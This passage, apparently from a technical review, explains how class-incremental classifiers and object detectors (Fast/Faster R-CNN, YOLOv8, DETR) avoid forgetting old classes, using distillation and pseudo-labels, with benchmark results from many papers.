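Another approach is to avoid creating the bias. When no old images are available, Masana and colleagues recommend computing the classification loss over only the new classes' outputs, so that the bird labels no longer directly push down the scene scores. They found that this caused less forgetting than a loss over all classes and made plain fine-tuning a much stronger baseline. However, the old and new scores still lack a common scale.

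Rebuffi and colleagues' results show that much of the damage can come from the output layer. Their method, iCaRL, doesn't use that layer at test time. It has to store images from old classes, and it averages the features of each class's stored images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. With the same training, this raised average accuracy from 36.6% to 57.0% when classes were added two at a time, but only from 68.2% to 68.6% when they were added fifty at a time. The averages change with the features, whereas the output weights can stop matching them.

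Vahedifar and Zhang (2025), in *No Forgetting Learning*, tried to reduce the bias without storing images. Their basic method, NFL, starts with a warm-up like Li and Hoiem's. It then freezes the new output layer and trains the shared parameters and the old output layer with distillation. Finally, it trains all the parameters jointly, using a second set of soft targets from the partly adapted network. An extended version, NFL+, adds an autoencoder that limits changes to features the old task used, and a correction that rescales the old network's logits before distillation.

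With ImageNet's 1,000 classes split into ten tasks, LwF scored 11.2% in the class-incremental setting, NFL 27.2% and NFL+ 38.4%, with standard deviations of about four or five points. When the task was known, LwF scored 42.6% and NFL 40.2%. NFL was no better than LwF within tasks, so its gain on the single list seems to come from choosing better between tasks.

The correction in NFL+ can't raise all the old scores together, because it works through a distillation loss over the old classes. It can widen the differences between them, raising the highest old score and lowering the others, which may be enough to give an old class the highest score overall. The 11-point difference between NFL and NFL+ also includes the effect of the autoencoder. Vahedifar and Zhang train the autoencoder on each task's images before discarding them, so someone who has only downloaded a finished network can use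 NFL but not NFL+.

LwF may have been an unusually weak baseline in these experiments. Even when the task was known, it lost an average of 58.6 points on earlier tasks, while Oren and Wolf's ResNets lost fewer than five on their smaller datasets.

Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that methods like LwF are not enough on their own for class-incremental learning. They suggest that a network may have to compare old and new classes, either during training through replay or at test time. To test the second option, they trained a separate generative model for each class and assigned each image to the class whose model fit it best. This classifier scored 46.8% on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, three points below joint training and 21 points above LwF. The method keeps no old images, but it has to train each class's model while that class's images are available.

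## Object detectors: matching the old detector's outputs

Object detectors choose from a single list of classes, the setting in which LwF did worst with classifiers. However, their new images are more helpful because they can contain objects from the old classes. A photograph of a gull contains none of the car parks a classifier was trained on earlier, but a photograph used to train a detector on horses often includes a rider, and the detector may already be trained to detect people.

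### Missing annotations

Someone adding horses to a person detector draws boxes around the horses and leaves the riders unmarked. Ordinary training treats the unmarked riders as background, so it lowers the person score on real people, which directly contradicts the old labels. By contrast, training a classifier on new images lowers the old classes' scores only on pictures of other things.

Peng, Zhao and Lovell (2020), in *Faster ILOD*, counted missing annotations in PASCAL VOC. If television is the new class and the other 19 are old, the 256 training images contain 408 unlabelled objects, or 60% of all the objects in them. If aeroplane is the new class, 55 objects, or 22%, are unlabelled. The old classes that appear also vary a great deal. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Non Co-occurrence with Unlabeled In-the-wild Data for Incremental Object Detection*, found many chairs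 and people in the television images, but no cows, horses or boats.

The unmarked riders help LwF. The frozen old detector identifies them as people, so its outputs provide targets on real old-task objects. This makes it much easier to satisfy the second premise of the argument for LwF, that new images can stand in for old ones.

### Which outputs to match

*Incremental Learning of Object Detectors without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2017) adapted LwF to the Fast R-CNN detector. A separate program proposes about 2,000 boxes per image. The network computes features for the whole image, pools the features inside each box and passes them to two output layers. One scores each class and background, and the other gives a separate set of corrections for each class to fit the box more tightly around the object.

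Shmelkov and colleagues deliberately chose a detector that uses a separate program to propose boxes. The program doesn't use class information and does not change during training, so missing annotations can't cause it to skip old objects.

The method uses two copies of the old detector. One stays frozen, and the other gets randomly initialised outputs for the new classes. For each new image, the frozen copy scores 2,000 proposed regions. The method picks 64 at random from the 128 with the lowest background scores, and trains the second copy to match the frozen copy's outputs on them. Most of the 2,000 regions show things like sky or wall, and matching the old detector's outputs there does little to preserve the old classes. When the researchers added five classes one at a time, sampling from all 2,000 regions instead of those 128 lowered the final score from 62.4 to 46.0 mAP.

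The distillation loss on the chosen regions is

L_dist = (1 / (N |C_A|)) Σ [(ȳ_A − ȳ_B)² + (t_A − t_B)²]

N is the number of regions (64) and |C_A| is the number of old classes. The subscript A marks the frozen detector and B the one in training. ȳ stands for the class scores (logits) after subtracting their average for that region, and t for the box corrections. The sum runs over the regions and the old classes. The full loss adds L_dist, multiplied by λ, to the detector's ordinary loss on the new labels. Shmelkov and colleagues set λ to 1. At 0.1 the detector forgot more of the old classes, and at 10 training became unstable and the detector did worse on the new classes.

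At very high temperatures, LwF's original loss approaches a squared difference between centred logits. When television was the new class, cross-entropy without softening preserved the old classes about as well as the squared difference did (68.1 mAP against 68.3), but scored lower on television (52.0 against 58.3).

Centring the scores leaves the loss unchanged when all the old scores fall together, which is a weakness of LwF with classifiers. But a detector's old scores include one for background, as Peng and colleagues make explicit in their version of the loss, so the loss rises if the person score falls and the background score doesn't. The new classes are compared with the same background score, which gives old and new scores a common reference point that the scene and bird classes lacked. The unlabelled riders also serve as negative examples for the new horse output.

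### How much the old classes kept

The table gives Shmelkov and colleagues' results on VOC, as mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. In one experiment they added television to 19 old classes, and in the other they added ten new classes to ten old ones.

| | 19 old classes | Television | 10 old classes | 10 new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 68.4 | none | 65.8 | none |
| Plain training | 25.0 | 52.1 | 12.8 | 64.5 |
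| Plain training, convolutional layers frozen | 53.5 | 43.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Only the new outputs trained | 67.9 | 41.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Distillation of class scores only | 68.5 | 62.7 | 58.7 | 63.1 |
| Distillation of scores and boxes | 68.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| Joint training | 69.6 | 73.9 | 68.4 | 71.3 |

(The paper's summary gives 69.1 for the old classes when only the new outputs were trained, but its per-class scores average 67.9.)

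Full distillation avoided almost all of the loss from plain training when the researchers added one class, and 95% of it when they added ten. LwF did far worse with classifiers that had a single list of classes. The new classes did less well than the old ones. Television scored 15.6 points below joint training. The researchers attribute this gap to its few hundred training images, which were too few to show the full variety of things that are not televisions.

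With the convolutional layers frozen, plain training still lowered the old classes' scores by 15 points, so changes to the output layers alone can do a lot of harm. Freezing those layers too preserved the old classes almost completely, but television then scored 16.7 points less than with distillation. As with classifiers, the old features were not good enough for the new class.

Missing annotations probably caused much of the forgetting in plain training. After the detector trained on televisions, six old classes scored exactly 9.1: bottle, chair, dining table, person, potted plant and sofa. These are the six classes that Dong and colleagues found most often without labels in the television images. The 2007 version of VOC scoring averages precision at eleven levels of recall, so a score of 9.1, one eleventh of the maximum, means the detector found almost none of the objects. Cows and horses,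 which never appear in the television images, kept scores of about 50. Missing annotations can't explain all of the forgetting, since boats don't appear in those images either and their score still fell from 55.7 to 16.5.

With distillation, the person class scored 70.4 and the chair class 45.0, both within 0.2 points of their original scores. Plain training did the most damage to classes that appeared often in the new images, so the old detector had many real examples of them to respond to.

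The same method worked on COCO. After learning 40 classes and then the other 40, the detector scored 37.4 mAP on all 80 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 38.1 for joint training. On COCO's stricter metric, which averages mAP over several IoU thresholds, the detector scored 21.3, compared with 22.6 for joint training.

### Does the method need old objects in the new images?

Shmelkov and colleagues tested whether the new images have to come from the same dataset as the old ones. They trained on ten VOC classes and then added the other ten using COCO photographs. The new classes scored 48.2, compared with 63.1 when the new images came from VOC. The old classes dropped only slightly, from 63.2 to 61.4. But COCO includes all 20 VOC classes, and its everyday scenes probably contained plenty of old objects, so the test doesn't show how the old classes would score without them.

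Dong and colleagues argue that earlier methods succeed largely because the new training images contain unlabelled objects from the old classes, and that in most real applications the old and new classes don't appear together. The standard experiments create this overlap by splitting one dataset by class, so a photograph of a person on a sofa can be used in both training stages. Dong and colleagues instead distil on unlabelled photographs from elsewhere, choosing those in which the old detector, or one trained on the new classes, detects an object with high confidence.

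Liu, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Task Incremental Learning for Object Detection*, used two datasets with very different images and no shared classes. KITTI has street scenes for autonomous driving, and Kitchen has objects in kitchens. Each task had its own output layers and network for proposing regions, but the two tasks shared most of the layers that compute features. They used distillation to match features instead of outputs, giving more weight to areas that seemed to contain objects.

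| Old task → new task | Joint training, old task | Plain training, old task | Feature distillation, old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets → kitchens | 53.7 | 10.9 | 36.6 |
| Kitchens → streets | 70.9 | 9.2 | 20.5 |

Distillation closed 60% of the gap between plain and joint training in one direction and only 18% in the other. Separate output layers should have made the problem easier. These results support Dong and colleagues' concern, but they come from a different distillation loss, so they can't be compared directly with the VOC scores.

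A milder change had less effect. *YOLO-IOD* introduces a version of COCO that keeps each image in a single stage and groups classes that often occur together. In one standard four-stage split, each image appears in 1.84 stages on average, so an old detector often produces targets for photographs it trained on. Four recent methods scored between 0.6 and 2.0 points lower on the stricter version. Two of them also used replay, and some new images still contained old objects, so this mainly shows that reusing images had not inflated the earlier scores by much.

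### Finding objects and naming them

Fast R-CNN relies on a slow outside program to propose regions. Its successor, Faster R-CNN, replaces that program with a small network that learns to propose them. Shmelkov and colleagues had avoided this design because training on images with missing annotations might teach the proposal network to ignore old objects. If it stopped proposing regions around people, the later layers could not recognise them.

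Peng and colleagues found that the region proposal network was fairly robust to missing labels. It learns from 256 candidate boxes per image, sampled from several thousand. In one photograph of a horse and a person, with only the horse labelled, 22 of the 8,874 candidates counted as positive examples and 7,476 as negative. Only four of the negatives closely fitted the person and so were wrong. A sample with all 22 positives and 234 negatives would include one of those four about one time in eight. The distillation loss also sends gradients back through the whole detector, which encourages it to keep responding to old objects.

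Their own method, Faster ILOD, adds two distillation terms to Shmelkov and colleagues' loss, one for the shared features and one for the region proposals. These terms penalise the new detector when its feature or proposal score is lower than the old detector's, but not when it is higher, since a higher value may help with the new classes.

| Setting | Output distillation only | Faster ILOD | Joint training |
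|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 19 classes + 1 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| VOC, 15 + 5 | 66.4 | 67.9 | 70.5 |
| VOC, 10 + 10 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 70.5 |
| COCO, 40 + 40, IoU 0.5 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 42.7 |

All these scores cover old and new classes together. The extra terms added only 0.8 to 1.6 points, so most of the improvement came from matching the final outputs. The larger benefit of the newer design was speed, since it took 110 milliseconds per image instead of 1,397.

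*Re-examining Distillation for Continual Object Detection* (Verwimp, Yang and colleagues, 2022) traced the remaining problem to the stage that classifies regions. In the VOC experiment with ten old and ten new classes, the region proposals in a Faster ILOD detector covered more than 98% of the labelled objects in both groups. Removing distillation from the feature layers lowered the overall score by only 0.1 points. But without distillation, classification got much worse, and the detector forgot all but two of the old classes.

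Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector*, swapped parts between detectors to examine forgetting in each part separately. They trained a Faster R-CNN on VOC in four stages of five classes each. When the first-stage detector used region proposals from the fourth-stage one, its score on the first five classes fell only from 77.4 to 76.1. The score barely changed when they kept the original class decisions and took only the box corrections from later detectors, but it fell quickly when the later detectors also chose the classes. They suggest that tasks conflict over an object's class but not over how to fit a box around it.

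A detector may still forget its box corrections if training does nothing to preserve them. Wu and colleagues' detectors trained on pseudo-labels for old objects, which include boxes. In Shmelkov and colleagues' experiment, leaving the boxes out of the distillation loss lowered scores on the ten old classes by 4.5 points.

### When the old detector is confidently wrong

Faster ILOD's weakness was in learning new classes. Verwimp and colleagues found that, in the same VOC experiment, the detector correctly classified 76.2% of the new-class objects it found. It mistook 17.9% for another class, which was an old class in 84% of cases, and labeled 5.9% as background. On average, the new classes reached 80% of their score under joint training, but tables, potted plants and televisions reached only about 60%.

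These errors occur because the old images contained unlabelled objects of the future classes, which the first round of training taught the detector to classify as background or as one of the old classes. Tables often stand beside chairs, an old class, so the old detector was trained on images with many unlabelled tables. Its median background score was 7.4 on a table but only 0.9 on a dog, which rarely appears with the old classes. When tables later get labels, the distillation loss trains the new detector to keep classifying them as background, while the ordinary loss trains it to classify them as tables.

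Verwimp and colleagues propose two changes to the distillation loss. The simpler one leaves out any region whose IoU with a labelled new object is above 0.5. The old detector was never trained with correct labels for such objects, so there is no reason to copy its output.

Other regions contain only part of a new object, and discarding all of them would also lose useful targets for old objects. For these regions, they replace the squared difference with a Huber loss. If d is the difference between the old and new logits, this loss is d²/2 when |d| is below a threshold δ, and δ(|d| − δ/2) when it is above. Suppose δ is 1 and the new detector has to move a logit by 7. Half the squared difference would give a loss of 24.5 and a gradient of 7 pulling the logit back toward its old value. The Huber loss is 6.5, with a gradient of 1. The two losses are equal for differences below δ, which are typical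 of old objects.

| VOC, 10 + 10 | Old classes | New classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster ILOD | 69.8 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| Huber loss | 71.2 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| Leaving out regions on new objects | 69.5 | 59.7 | 64.6 |
| Both changes | 66.2 | 64.7 | 65.5 |

Each change by itself raised scores on the new classes with almost no loss on the old ones. Together they raised the new-class score by 10.2 points and lowered the old-class score by 3.6. The detector assigned 5,641 regions on new objects to old classes, down from 10,159. When the researchers added five classes or one, the combined version improved both old and new scores.

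On COCO, with 40 old and 40 new classes, they report 26.4 mAP on the strict average, against 20.6 for Faster ILOD. Most of this 5.8-point lead probably comes from their stronger detector, which scored 31.5 with joint training, compared with 22.5 for Faster ILOD's. The improved version finished 16% below its joint-training score, while Faster ILOD finished only 8% below. The VOC comparison also used different training schedules, so its gains are only approximate.

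Dong and colleagues deal with part of the same conflict by adding the new detector's probabilities for all the new classes to its background probability before matching it to the old detector. Suppose horse is a new class, and the old detector gives a horse 0.95 for background and 0.05 for person. A new detector that gives it 0.90 for horse, 0.05 for background and 0.05 for person then matches exactly. This doesn't help when the old detector classified the horse as a cow, because the loss still pushes the new detector to predict cow.

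The old detector's mistakes on new objects may still contain useful information. It may label an apple as an orange because the two share features worth preserving. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Symbiosis-Inspired Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Object Detection*, tested this on COCO with 70 old and 10 new classes. Their baseline, which used the old detector's confident boxes as labels, scored 41.2. Also training the new detector to copy the old one's raw outputs on regions that overlapped new objects lowered the score to 41.1. The score rose to 42.3 when a small extra network first moved each region's features towards the average for confident detections of the same old class. Distilling the confident detections alone accounted for about 0.3 points of the gain over the baseline, so the old detector's corrected responses to new objects added about 0.8 points.

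### YOLO and its 8,400 boxes

Fast R-CNN and Faster R-CNN work in two stages, first proposing regions and then classifying them. One-stage detectors such as YOLO skip the proposals and predict boxes at every point of a grid. *Teach YOLO to Remember* (De Monte, Dalle Pezze and Susto, 2025) explains why this makes ordinary LwF a poor fit. YOLOv8 uses three grids, of 20 × 20, 40 × 40 and 80 × 80 points, so it always predicts 8,400 boxes, even for an image with no objects. It then discards every box whose class score is too low. Training never required the coordinates of those boxes to be meaningful, but plain LwF trains the new detector to reproduce them all.

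Other one-stage detectors have the same problem. *SID* (2020) reports that the raw box outputs of one such detector, CenterNet, are very noisy, and that distilling only selected outputs improved on LwF by 15.8 to 19.5 mAP. Zeng and colleagues list results for a third design, GFLv1, on COCO with 40 old and 40 new classes. LwF scored 17.2, while ERD, which matches only the old detector's stronger responses, scored 36.9.

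De Monte and colleagues made four changes to LwF for YOLOv8, and they call the result YOLO LwF.

YOLOv8 predicts the distance from a grid point to each side of a box by assigning probabilities to 16 possible values and taking their weighted average. Plain LwF matches the raw scores behind these probabilities with a squared loss. Adding 5 to all 16 scores would leave the predicted distance unchanged, but the squared loss would penalise it heavily. YOLO LwF's most important change is to compare the probabilities instead, using cross-entropy at a temperature of 2.

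Next, each box's distillation loss is multiplied by the old detector's highest class score for that box, so boxes that probably contain nothing add little to the loss. Third, the ordinary loss no longer trains the old classes' scores on the new labels, because missing annotations would push those scores towards zero. Finally, the class-score distillation gets a weight that depends on how much the old and new detectors' boxes overlap. The aim is to match classes more closely when both boxes cover the same object, but the printed formula, 1 minus the IoU, would do the opposite.

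The next table shows results on VOC, with ten old and ten new classes, as the changes are added one by one. Joint training scored 78.5 on all 20 classes.

| | Old classes | New classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 72.8 | 36.4 |
| LwF | 50.7 | 63.8 | 57.3 |
| + cross-entropy for boxes | 71.0 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| + weights from class confidence | 71.5 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| + old classes left out of the ordinary loss | 72.9 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
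| + weights from box overlap (YOLO LwF) | 72.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |

Changing the loss for the boxes accounted for 20.3 of the 22 points gained on the old classes. Giving less weight to boxes that probably contain nothing added only half a point, even though it addresses the noise most directly. So the way plain LwF compared box outputs seems to have done more damage than the number of empty boxes.

Plain LwF might also have done better if De Monte and colleagues had tuned its λ, which they fixed at 1, the value Shmelkov and colleagues had chosen for a different detector. When De Monte and colleagues adapted ERD to YOLOv8, lowering one of its loss weights from 1 to 0.01 raised the score on the new classes from 32.1 to 66.2 without harming performance on the old ones.

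On COCO, with 40 old and 40 new classes, the problem is far from solved.

| COCO, 40 + 40 | Old classes | New classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 27.1 | 13.6 |
| LwF | 26.9 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| ERD | 28.6 | 15.1 | 21.9 |
| YOLO LwF | 23.8 | 25.5 | 24.6 |
| Joint training | not reported | not reported | 37.3 |

YOLO LwF had the best overall score of the distillation methods because it learned the new classes. It preserved less of the old ones than plain LwF did, and it scored 12.7 points, or 34%, below joint training. De Monte and colleagues used the smallest version of YOLOv8, with 3.2 million parameters, so the network may have had little capacity for both sets of classes, though the same network did much better with joint training.

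The gap to joint training is much smaller with a stronger starting network. *YOLO-IOD* starts from YOLO-World, a detector already trained on large datasets to match image regions with text descriptions. For distillation, it passes the new detector's features through the old detector's frozen output layers and compares the results with the old detector's own outputs. It also uses a second teacher trained only on the new classes, updates a small share of the weights at each stage, and adds pseudo-labels. On the same COCO split, it scored 53.0, which is 1.5 points below joint training.

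ERD's results depend heavily on the starting network. ERD finished 15.4 points below joint training on the small YOLOv8 but only 4.6 points below it when it started from YOLO-World. YOLO-World had probably been trained on many of the 80 COCO classes before the first stage began, so it had less to learn in the later stages and its weights needed to change less.

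## Object detectors: the old detector's boxes as pseudo-labels

Someone adding horses to a person detector could draw the missing boxes around riders in the new photographs by hand. Pseudo-labelling uses the old detector's confident boxes instead. The new detector trains on these and the human-drawn boxes together, and its loss treats both kinds alike. *Continual Object Detection* credits Guan and colleagues with showing that this can be enough to deal with forgetting, provided old objects appear in the new images.

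### The procedure

Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a typical version in *CL3DOD*. Their detector finds road users in 3D laser scans, but the steps are the same for photographs.

1. Run a frozen copy of the old detector on each new image and record every box with its class and confidence.
2. Discard the boxes whose confidence is below a threshold.
3. Discard any remaining box whose IoU with a human-labelled new object is above 0.7.
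4. Add the boxes that are left to the human labels.
5. Starting from the old weights, train the new detector on the merged labels with its ordinary loss.

The procedure adds no term to the loss, so there is no λ to set. The main choice is the confidence threshold, and without the old data, there are no old labels to tune it on. Khan and colleagues used 0.40 on one dataset and 0.55 on another.

### One photograph at two thresholds

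Suppose the old classes include person and cow, and horse is the new class. A photograph shows a horse and its rider, but annotators labeled only the horse. The old detector's three strongest boxes, with invented numbers, are as follows:

| Old detector's box | Confidence | IoU with the horse label | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, around the horse | 0.70 | 0.93 | dropped for overlap | dropped for overlap |
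| Person, around the rider | 0.45 | 0.18 | kept | dropped |
| Person, around a fence post | 0.35 | 0 | kept | dropped |

At a threshold of 0.5, the only label left is the horse, so the rider counts as background and has a target of 0. The gradient on the person score (probability minus target) is then +0.45, and training lowers that score on a real person. Over many such photographs, the new detector learns to classify people on horseback as background. People whom the old detector detected with high confidence keep their labels, so detection gets worse for those it scored low.

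At a threshold of 0.3, the rider's target is 1 and the gradient is −0.55, which correctly raises the person score. But the fence post also gets a target of 1, and its gradient of −0.65 is larger in magnitude because the old detector was less sure of it. A new detector that trains on many such labels will report people at fence posts more confidently than the old one did, and its precision will fall.

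A threshold of 0.4 would get both boxes right in this photograph, but in the next it might discard a distant rider that scored 0.3 and keep a scarecrow that scored 0.6.

The cow box shows why the procedure needs the overlap filter. The old detector was not trained on horses and labels this one a cow, with higher confidence than it assigns to the rider. Without the filter, the same animal would have two contradictory labels. The filter can also remove correct boxes. A person stretched out on a bench fills nearly the same box as the bench, so if bench is the new class, the person's label may be removed and the person treated as background. Zeng and colleagues criticise earlier methods for discarding such overlapping detections, although simply copying the old detector's outputs in those regions did not help in their own experiment.

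### What the threshold removes

Matching raw outputs would instead give the new detector target person scores of 0.45 on the rider and 0.35 on the post. Both gradients would start at zero, so training would not erase the rider detection or strengthen the one on the post. It would also push the detector to keep its cow response on the horse, which conflicts with the human label.

A threshold discards thousands of nearly empty boxes, but also every correct detection that scores below it. As with any pseudo-label, the boxes it keeps no longer record the old detector's uncertainty or its scores for other classes.

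Pseudo-labels also keep the old-class scores from all falling together, because the loss on a rider labelled as a person rises whenever the person score falls. Khan and colleagues' distillation loss can't prevent such a drop, since it centres the old-class scores before comparing them.

Pseudo-labels are particularly convenient for DETR (the Detection Transformer) and its successors, which predict a set of objects directly. These detectors start from several hundred vectors, called queries, and turn each one into a box with class scores. During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with one query, choosing the pairs that match best overall. The loss then trains the unpaired queries to predict background.

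This design makes raw outputs hard to match. *Focus, Align, and Sustain* shows that the query paired with a given old object keeps changing during training, so the same query can describe a rider in the old detector and a fence in the new one. The paper's detector scored 39.9 on COCO with pseudo-labels but no distillation. Copying the old outputs query by query lowered the score to 37.7. Pairing the two detectors' outputs before comparing them gave 41.1, and starting both detectors' queries from the same places in the image gave 43.0.

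Pseudo-labels need none of this, because the usual pairing algorithm assigns each one to whichever query currently fits it best. They are also easy to get from a DETR detector. *SDDGR* (2024) describes combining each query's highest-scoring class with that query's box if the score exceeds the threshold.

### CL-DETR, MD-DETR and label propagation

CL-DETR, from 2023, applied pseudo-labels to Deformable DETR, the DETR variant that much of the later work uses. According to Zeng and colleagues, it filters the old detector's boxes by confidence and overlap. It can also store some old images for replay, and its results depend heavily on them. For COCO with 70 old and 10 new classes, Zeng and colleagues list scores of 40.4 with stored images and 35.8 without. On DIOR, a dataset of aerial photographs, with 10 old and 10 new classes, stored images raised CL-DETR's old-class score from 42.2 to 64.4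 at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

MD-DETR (2024) freezes most of a pre-trained detector and stores new knowledge in prompts, which are small trainable vectors. It retrieves prompts for each image and feeds them into the last part of the network. *Parameterized Prompt for Incremental Object Detection* (An, Diao and colleagues, 2025) adopts MD-DETR's pseudo-labelling step, which uses a single confidence threshold.

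Pseudo-labels help even when most of the detector is frozen, because the trainable parts still learn from images in which old objects count as background. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Degradation*, measured the effect in a detector built on the same design, which learned COCO in four stages. With a separate set of prompts for each stage, pseudo-labels raised the final score on old classes from 46.0 to 59.9. When the detector also had prompts shared by all stages, the gain was smaller, from 56.9 to 61.3.

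An and colleagues point out that old objects keep appearing in the new images, so the prompts for each new task also encode information about the old classes. This makes it harder for the detector to retrieve the most relevant prompts for an object. An and colleagues replace the store of prompts with a small network that generates them and is carried over from task to task.

*Replay Consolidation with Label Propagation for Continual Object Detection* (RCLPOD, 2024) applies pseudo-labeling to stored images. An image saved at an early stage has boxes only for that stage's classes, so when it is replayed later, objects from newer classes count as background. RCLPOD fills in missing labels and balances how often each class appears in the stored set. It changes only the stored information, so it uses no more memory than ordinary replay.

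### How much pseudo-labels preserve on their own

*Focus, Align, and Sustain* tests pseudo-labels separately from the rest of its method, on COCO with 70 old and 10 new classes. Fine-tuning reduced the score on the old classes from 48.0 to zero, and simple pseudo-labelling brought it back only to 32.4. Pseudo-labelling did not hurt the new classes. The paper's averages imply that they scored about 33 with it and about 31 with fine-tuning.

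Other experiments give very different results. In *STAR-IOD*, from the same group as *Beyond Prompt Degradation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on ten classes of DIOR and then on the other ten. Khan and colleagues used two driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI. The scoring rules differ between datasets, so only the last column is comparable between rows.

| Experiment | Data, old + new classes | Old classes before | After fine-tuning | After pseudo-labels alone | Share of fine-tuning's loss avoided |
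|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Focus, Align, and Sustain* | COCO, 70 + 10 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 32.4 | 68% |
| Zeng and colleagues | COCO, 70 + 10 | 46.4 | not reported | 41.5 | unknown |
| *STAR-IOD* | DIOR, 10 + 10 | 45.6 | 1.5 | 30.4 | 66% |
| Khan and colleagues | nuScenes, 3 + 3 | 46.3 | 8.2 | 46.2 | over 99% |
| Khan and colleagues | KITTI, 3 + 2 | 79.0 | 0.1 | 62.9 | 80% |

The first two rows use the same type of detector and the same numbers of classes, yet the loss with pseudo-labels was 15.6 points in one and 4.9 in the other. Zeng and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.4 and an overlap limit of 0.7. *Focus, Align, and Sustain* gives no threshold for its simple version, and the first 70 classes may also differ between the two papers. The loss of 15.6 points therefore applies to one implementation, and a more careful one may do much better.

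The full method in *Focus, Align, and Sustain* loses only 1.1 points on the old classes, but the improvement doesn't come from better labels. Most DETR queries cover background, and the paper argues that their gradients outweigh those from the few real objects. Starting the queries from parts of the image that resemble known classes raised the old-class score from 32.4 to 40.7. Distillation at those same places raised it to 44.5, and replay, using a memory equal to 10% of the training set, raised it to 46.9. Replay isn't possible without old images, so the method would then end at the distillation step, 3.5 points below the starting score.

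Khan and colleagues let the same scenes recur in both stages with different labels, so the near-perfect result on nuScenes may depend on the old detector labelling scenes it had trained on. But they applied the same rule to KITTI, where pseudo-labels alone lost 16 points. In the complete version of their method, pedestrians and cyclists lost 12.9 and 11.4 points, nearly as much as the 14.2 that cars lost, so the cause must be more general than confusion between cars, an old class, and vans, a new one.

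### Why one threshold does not suit every class

The same confidence score can indicate a correct detection in one class and a false one in another. Suppose that correct detections of cars usually score around 0.8 and false ones around 0.4, while correct detections of harbours score around 0.45 and false ones around 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 works for cars but leaves most harbours labelled as background, while lowering it to 0.3 keeps the harbours but also accepts the false cars.

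*STAR-IOD* sets a threshold for each old class from the old detector's scores for that class. While training on the new images, it collects up to 20,000 recent scores per class, ignoring those below 0.3. It then uses k-means clustering to split them into a low and a high group, keeping scores as close as possible to their group's average. The lowest score in the high group becomes the threshold. For example, scores of 0.32, 0.35, 0.38, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.75 would give a threshold of 0.62, and scores of 0.31, 0.33, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.50 a threshold of 0.45.

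This method needs no old images or labels, so someone who had only downloaded the old detector could use it. Its weakness is that clustering always produces two groups, even for a class whose detections are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A class whose correct detections score below 0.3 gets no labels.

The next table compares the thresholds on DIOR, where the old classes started at 45.6. These runs apparently also used distillation, since the scores are much higher than the 30.4 from pseudo-labels alone.

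| Threshold | Old classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every class | 38.7 | 43.6 |
| 0.3 for every class | 40.1 | 44.9 |
| 0.4 for every class | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| Set by clustering, scores above 0.1 | 40.5 | 44.1 |
| Set by clustering, scores above 0.3 | 41.1 | 46.5 |

Clustering scored 1.0 point higher on the old classes than the best fixed threshold, a small gain compared with the 28.9 points that pseudo-labels added to fine-tuning. It still needed a hand-picked lower limit on the scores, and that limit affected the result about as much as the choice of method did.

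Classes that the old detector detected poorly still tended to lose the most points. After the second stage of the full method, harbours had fallen from 57.1 to 38.0 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while toll stations stayed at 82.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the old detector's unreliable outputs, which the new detector copies along with the good ones. The pattern has exceptions. Aeroplanes started at 65.9 and lost 13.0 points, while vehicles started lower, at 58.8, and lost 5.8.

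A threshold on pseudo-labels can't help with a class that the detector never learned. On a second aerial dataset, the final score for helicopters was 0.9, compared with 36.7 for joint training. Their score was already low before later training could cause forgetting. It was only 3.6 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 right after the stage that introduced them, against 64.3 for joint training. The *STAR-IOD* detector recognises classes by comparing image regions with text, and the researchers attribute the problem to the similarity between its representations of the word "helicopter" and the word "plane", a class introduced earlier.

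Another option is to keep uncertain labels but lower their target values. *YOLO-IOD* uses the old detector's confidence as the target, so the rider's target would be 0.45 instead of 1 and the fence post's would be 0.35. An additional loss term discourages the new detector from assigning high confidence to boxes that had low confidence. This brings pseudo-labels closer to soft targets, though only for boxes the old detector returned and only for their top class.

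### Checking doubtful boxes against prototypes

*Beyond Prompt Degradation* uses both confidence and feature similarity to decide which boxes become labels. Boxes with confidence above 0.5 become labels straight away. Boxes between 0.2 and 0.5 become labels only if the features inside them are similar enough to a prototype, the average of the features from correctly classified objects of the same class. In the worked example, this could in principle keep the rider and reject the fence post, which a single confidence threshold can't be relied on to do.

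The table gives the scores on old classes, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, as the detector learned COCO in four stages.

| | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 76.9 | 63.1 | 57.6 |
| Prototypes for boxes between 0.2 and 0.5 | 77.2 | 65.7 | 61.3 |

The advantage grew from 0.3 to 3.7 points, probably because each stage's detector supplies the labels for the next, so mistakes build up. *VLM-PL* (2024), which uses a vision-language model to improve pseudo-labels, shows examples of such mistakes on VOC.

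It is less clear that the prototypes themselves cause the gain. The comparison has no version that accepts every box above 0.2 or 0.3, so part of the gain may come from having more labels. Raising the required similarity from 0.5 to 0.7 also didn't change the final old-class score. The researchers conclude that correct but uncertain detections lie close to their prototypes, but the score would also stay the same if the similarity check rejected very few boxes.

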